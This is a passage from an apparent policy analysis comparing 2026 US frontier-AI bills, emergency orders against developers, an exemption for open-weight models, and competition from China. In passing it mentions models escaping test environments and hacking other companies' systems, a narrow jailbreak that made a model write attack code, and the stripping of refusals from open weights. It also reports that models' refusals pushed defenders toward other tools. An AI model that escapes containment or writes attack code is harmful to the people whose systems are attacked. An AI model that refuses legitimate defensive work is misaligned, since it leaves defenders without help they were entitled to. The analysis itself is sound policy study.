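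A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order but could choose the hearing officer. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

The July bill would make this the only procedure by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have stopped the June order against Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that export controls still applied.

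The bill also covers containment failures better than the state laws do. It requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containment.

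Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards and does not override stronger state laws. The July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that version targeted. The revision may also have changed the July bill's time limits and appeal rights.

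Of these bills, Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest permission requirement. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would evaluate the models.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep.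 Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system it considered capable of "catastrophic harm".

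The table compares the four bills, using the July text for FRONTIER. Dashes mark points that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Any planned release of an advanced model | Failure to meet federal standards, or a serious and immediate danger | A system capable of catastrophic harm |
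| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Department of Homeland Security |
| Approval before release? | No | Yes | Federal tests, with a power to block | – |
| How long does a block last? | Up to 45 days, then 90-day periods | Until the model is approved | – | – |
| What appeal exists? | A hearing, then a federal court | – | Sponsors promise due process | – |
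| Is internal use covered? | Yes | – | Yes | – |

The bills are at an early stage. The July FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors published on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

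Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats are due to take control of Congress that month, which could help bills whose sponsors are mostly Democrats, but President Trump could still veto them. The administration is also acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

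### A narrow jailbreak three days after launch

In June, by Anthropic's account, roughly the following happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model, which has strong hacking ability, and three days later a researcher found a narrow jailbreak that got it to write attack code for one known flaw. Several weaker models can also do this.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to connect the jailbreak to a present or impending catastrophe, which would be difficult if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. But the developer could not rely entirely on the weaker models as a defence, because the bill excludes the risk from publicly accessible information only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Attack code available only from another company's chatbot would not qualify for this exclusion.

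The Secretary could still take the model offline before proving the case, because a provisional order requires no technical assessment. If the order arrived four days after launch and the developer requested a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have to decide by day 35, and the order would lapse by day 42 unless a final order replaced it. Until then, courts could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge reviewing whether the facts justified it.

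The developer would nevertheless be better protected than Anthropic was. The Secretary could limit the order to hacking requests, or to versions of the model without a particular safeguard, so that other customers kept their access. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. After fixing the jailbreak, the developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

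Under the MONITOR Act, the government would already have approved the model, so the jailbreak would also be evidence that the review had missed something. Officials might be reluctant to admit this, or might become much stricter with the next model. A sensible licence would set conditions in advance, such as a deadline for fixing minor jailbreaks and immediate suspension for severe ones. Without them, the developer and officials could repeat the June argument over how serious the bypass was.

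The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would already be inside the company and could test the jailbreak the same day. Jacobs says the bill's emergency power is for "a serious and immediate danger". A narrow jailbreak that adds no new capability would probably not qualify. The bill's liability rules seem better suited to a case like the Hugging Face attack.

The Kill Switch Act would give the developer less reassurance, because the test Law360 describes depends on what a system can do. A model with enough hacking ability might meet that test before anyone found a jailbreak. Requiring the developer to be able to shut down the model would make little difference here, since Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours without such a law.

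### Amodei's proposal to control training

Most of these bills would let officials act when a developer uses or releases a model. Dario Amodei's November proposal would also let the government block a risky training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

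The wait is meant to slow a process in which each model speeds up the development of its successor. It would give evaluators time to find a model's flaws before the model writes code or runs experiments for the next one. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's own experiment is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei proposes. A law binding every leading American developer would make a longer wait easier for companies to accept, because none would lose ground to domestic rivals by waiting.

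Such a law would have to define "much stronger", or a developer could train a series of slightly better models and claim that none triggered the wait. Inspectors would also need detailed access to the company's internal work, because outsiders cannot see whether a model is helping to design its successor.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would let CAISI require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing their models, and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The July FRONTIER Act could also stop a training run, but only if the run itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to show for a model that does not yet exist.

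### Who would benefit from the rules?

According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives this charge some support. In October the company confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The draft would also let developers pay the organisations that evaluated them, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

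*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November plan is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Schiff welcomed the companies' calls for regulation, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions.

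Evaluators could become lenient toward the developers that hire them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire evaluators that the Commerce Department had licensed as independent of the industry. These evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, so they would risk less by being lenient. The department could still revoke their licences. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, who would not depend on developers for business but would answer to the administration.

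Critics also worry that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than smaller competitors. The July FRONTIER Act deals with this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A startup would not need to hire an evaluator, but it could still receive an emergency order if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

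The July bill lets officials raise those thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to that company without going back to Congress.

### Delay and political abuse

Requiring approval could delay every release if the government had too few evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, says such a requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private evaluators.

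*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July bill for doing little to set up the office that would run it. A law that gives officials deadlines but no staff could lead to hasty decisions or long queues.

The SAFE AI Act could also take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months to start. GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat a far harder hacking test, launched only seven months after Claude Mythos Preview was announced. By the time the Act's evaluators began work, models could be much more capable than those its sponsors had in mind.

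The most serious objection to these bills is that the government could abuse them for political ends, given how it treated Anthropic. All three bills in the Transformer comparison would expand the powers of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official responsible for AI security and could overrule that official's advice on an emergency order. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could issue a provisional order just before an important launch.

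Supporters can reply that officials already have this kind of power, with fewer limits. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every emergency order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, so there would at least be a record of any false justification. An early court hearing on provisional orders would be a stronger safeguard, since those orders are the easiest to abuse.

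A licensing system carries a greater risk than emergency orders because officials can block a model simply by failing to approve it, whereas an emergency order requires them to act and give a reason. A licensing law could reduce this risk by treating a model as approved if officials missed a deadline, but an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through without finishing its tests.

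### Approval before release and the Constitution

A law that forbids expression until an official approves it is called a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court said any such system faces "a heavy presumption" against its validity. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Court required safeguards. The censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, any restraint before a court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly.

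If releasing a model counts as protected expression, the MONITOR Act would need similar safeguards. The July FRONTIER Act would also be vulnerable, even though it requires no approval before release, because a provisional order could block a model for weeks before a court considered the evidence. The bill allows claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could immediately argue that a particular provisional order violated its free speech.

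Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedents concern code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to restrict it because of what it could make a computer do.

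The *Corley* reasoning would help the government defend a limit on hacking ability. An order that stopped a model from carrying out cyberattacks would target what the model did, regardless of the opinions it expressed. An order that blocked the whole model would be harder to justify, because it would also cut users off from answers about history, medicine and politics. The case for protecting model weights is also weaker than for source code, because people cannot read weights as an explanation of anything. But people do read the model's answers, and a court might protect users' right to receive them. The First Amendment objection would be strongest if an official demanded different political answers as a condition of approval.

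Congress must also delegate its power clearly enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. This is a problem for orders such as the June export controls, which are based on old laws that do not clearly address access to AI models over the internet. A new law that explicitly let the Commerce Secretary block frontier models would largely solve it.

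Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. The Supreme Court very rarely strikes down a law for lacking one, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would probably be specific enough. The SAFE AI Act gives CAISI more discretion by letting it limit the growth of AI capabilities, so the final text would need to state the purpose of the limits and how CAISI should set them. But a precise threshold can stop officials from acting on a warning sign. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, the Hugging Face attack alone would probably not have justified an emergency order.

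## Effects on open models, foreign customers and Chinese competitors

In 2026, federal officials restricted only closed models from American companies. Customers who lost access, or feared losing it, could turn to open models that they run themselves, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Five Democratic senators warned the administration in an August letter that its unpredictable restrictions were giving customers a reason to switch.

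### The exemption for open models

The August review framework excludes open models because it defines a covered frontier model as closed, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. The administration wants those models to be widely used. On the day officials explained the framework to developers, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he hoped to make American open source "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", Nextgov reported. The administration argues that open models cut costs, help academic researchers and let users avoid sending sensitive data to a developer.

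Officials may not keep the exemption. They told companies the same day that they might extend the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models with frontier-level abilities. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it now covers those models.

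A developer cannot recall published weights, because deleting the original file does not delete users' copies. Users can also leave out the safety classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Removing the safeguards takes "minimal effort", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*.

A review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can still patch or withdraw a closed model afterward. Under the framework, officials give up their only chance to prevent an open model's release.

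Export controls are also weaker against open models, because the regulations exempt technology that anyone can obtain and pass on. The Commerce Department would probably have to act before the developer published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

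Hardware could give the government one way to limit the use of open Chinese models. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take 2.8 terabytes of memory. Most users would have to rent machines that large, and the government can regulate American companies that rent them out. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Such a rule would not stop people who own enough hardware or rent it from a foreign cloud company.

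### Open or closed release

The exemption gives developers a reason to publish weights, because doing so avoids a review that may take up to 30 days. It also avoids the framework's limits on employee access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks these limits apply to the developer's staff, so a company with a closed model may lose some use of it during that time.

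This incentive is probably too weak to change what OpenAI or Anthropic does with its best models. Both companies sell access to their models, and publishing the weights would let any cloud company sell the same service, which would cost the developer much more than a month of lost sales. The exemption matters more to companies that make money in other ways, such as Nvidia, which can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

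Smaller developers see both benefits and disadvantages in the exemption. Nolan reports that facing fewer regulatory obstacles could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". A bank, for example, might treat a federal review as a sign of quality, although the government does not promise that a reviewed model is safe. Other developers of open models do not know whether they could submit them for review.

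Many of these companies had opposed restrictions before they learned of the exemption. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, has more than 200 signatories, including small developers of open models such as Arcee AI, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. OpenAI and Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

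Another group, the Little Tech Association, represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies. It asked the White House not to restrict access to Chinese open models, according to Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026). The newspaper, which the Chinese government owns, has an interest in publicising such requests, but the request makes commercial sense because a ban would raise costs for startups that build on cheap Chinese models.

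In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan reported. Publication would at least let a small developer check whether the exemption covers its next model.

### What foreign customers and governments did

The June shutdown disrupted foreign customers less than it could have because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Most customers lost an upgrade rather than a service they had long relied on. But they also learned that a single letter from the US government could suddenly cut off their access to an American model.

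Legion LegalTech sued over its Canadian teams' loss of access. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm presumes that Anthropic did so to comply with the order. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, a similar order could cut them off without disrupting American businesses, which would leave foreign customers more exposed.

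HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access, but did not report how many did. A company could reasonably follow this advice without leaving its American supplier. Suppose losing a model would cost a company €10,000 a day, and it estimates a 20% chance of an 18-day shutdown in the coming year. Its expected loss is €36,000, so it could justify spending up to that much on a backup that fully prevented the loss. The backup could be an older American model, a European service or a Chinese open model on the company's own servers.

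Suppliers can also try to reassure foreign customers. RUSI notes that after President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. But Anthropic got the June controls lifted by negotiating, probably sooner than it could have won a lawsuit, so a promise to sue may do little to keep a service running.

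European governments and companies announced plans for their own AI around the time of the shutdown. RUSI describes a European Commission package that includes open-source tools developed in the EU and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

RUSI argues that the shutdown strengthened the case for such projects, but the timing does not show that it caused them. In April, the Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) had already summarised a CNAS article about growing demand for AI sovereignty, meaning countries' ability to develop and govern AI on their own terms. Chile's president had presented Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. The shutdown may have made politicians more willing to pay for these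 projects, but showing this would require budgets from before and after June.

European leaders met Amodei and Trump at the G7 summit in June but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI. It is unclear whether the US framework lets foreign governments become trusted partners. When Axios asked for comment on the framework in August, the European Union declined and Britain did not respond.

Claims about a broader move away from American models are mostly forecasts. RUSI expects developing countries to look for models elsewhere if access becomes more restricted. In India, Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the review makes it harder to know who will get frontier models. The risk consultancy RANE warned in June that the restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relayed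 a similar argument from CNBC days later. Both were published too early to measure how customers responded.

### Did Chinese developers gain?

The senators offered two pieces of evidence that they did. They wrote in the letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. They said the laboratory was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, but did not name it or give the dates they had compared.

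A sharp rise in the laboratory's share price on the first trading day after the order would suggest that investors expected it to win customers, but would not show that any customer had switched. A rise over several weeks is harder to interpret because other news also affects the price. If the laboratory was Zhipu AI, which is unconfirmed, its own progress could explain much of the rise. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported on 8 July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was among the models rapidly closing the gap with the frontier.

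Analysts usually compare a company's shares with those of similar companies. If, to use invented figures, the laboratory's shares rose 100% while those of other Chinese AI companies rose 60%, the difference of 40 percentage points would reflect news specific to the laboratory, including its new models. But if the American order lifted the whole Chinese industry, some of its effect would be in the 60%. The end of the controls on 30 June offers another test. If the shutdown caused the rise, the shares should have lost some of their gains that day, unless investors already expected the controls to end or thought Washington would impose new ones.

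In their other example, the senators wrote that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models' refusals made them of little use. The immediate cause was the developers' safeguards rather than a government ban, and Fable 5 was back on sale by then. But Anthropic had made Fable 5's hacking classifier stricter to satisfy the government, and the senators argued that American developers were overcorrecting under official pressure. The senators did not name the models that refused, so we can't tell from their letter whether the stricter classifier was responsible.

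This example supports a narrower claim than the senators make. Safeguards that block attackers can also push defenders towards Chinese models, even when the government restricts nobody's access. Developers can reduce the problem by giving verified defenders models with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but this only helps companies that were approved before they were attacked.

Chinese open models are popular. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, and the Centre for Future Generations finds that Qwen and DeepSeek dominate the use of open models worldwide. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen. But download counts do not measure sales or use, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers, and a researcher may download it repeatedly without using it. The counts exclude closed models such as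 Claude and GPT-5.6, so they cannot show whether customers left closed American models, and they do not compare use before and after 12 June.

Chinese developers also had other advantages that would have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had never gone offline. According to Govrin, Kimi K3 narrowly beat Fable 5 on a ranking of models for building web pages. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several programming tests at about 40% lower cost. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that customers can run and adapt Chinese open models themselves.

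The evidence so far shows that Chinese models are strong competitors, but not that American restrictions won them many customers. A better test would track what the same foreign businesses spent on American and Chinese models before and after the shutdown, and would separate the shutdown's effect from that of Kimi K3's release.

The exemption for open models probably made little difference to Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argued that a voluntary American review was never going to work for Chinese models, whose developers have little reason to submit them. Former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian, however, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese developers a "boost". Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the administration had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List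 over distillation.

### What a short delay costs

Defenders of short restrictions can reply that the American lead over China was long enough to allow them. In May, IAPS's *After Mythos* estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, about 8% of that lead, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. These delays affected sales more than research, because the developers could keep working on their next models. If a short delay prevented one serious attack on a hospital or power company, the benefit could easily outweigh two weeks of lost sales.

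However, the size of the American lead depends on the task. RUSI writes that some open models are approaching the frontier on hacking tests, but closed models are still better at the hardest exploits. Most customers buy a model for ordinary work such as programming, where Kimi K3 was already competitive by the summer. An American developer could therefore lose more business from a delay meant to stop hackers than a lead of seven or eight months suggests.

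The length of the US lead also limits how long any restriction can help. If the IAPS estimate is right, Chinese developers would match the hacking ability Claude Mythos Preview showed in April by about the end of 2026, and could then publish their models' weights. Just Security argues that controls may delay Chinese developers but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. A delay is still useful if defenders repair their software in the meantime.

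Restrictions could increase trust in American models. A foreign bank might prefer a model that government experts had tested, and restrictions might prevent a major attack using an American model, which could damage every American developer's reputation. But the bank benefits from the test only if it learns the result, and the US framework does not require officials to publish it. Customers could also plan much more easily around a delay announced in advance, with a known end date, than around an order that takes effect the same evening.

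Chinese models are not guaranteed to be free from political interference either. The senators warned of censorship and espionage, and the Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe would be replacing one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. Webster notes that Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In October, CNAS reported in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that Beijing had announced draft export controls, which could mean a retreat from its long support for open models. If Beijing stopped future releases, foreign users could still run the weights they already had.
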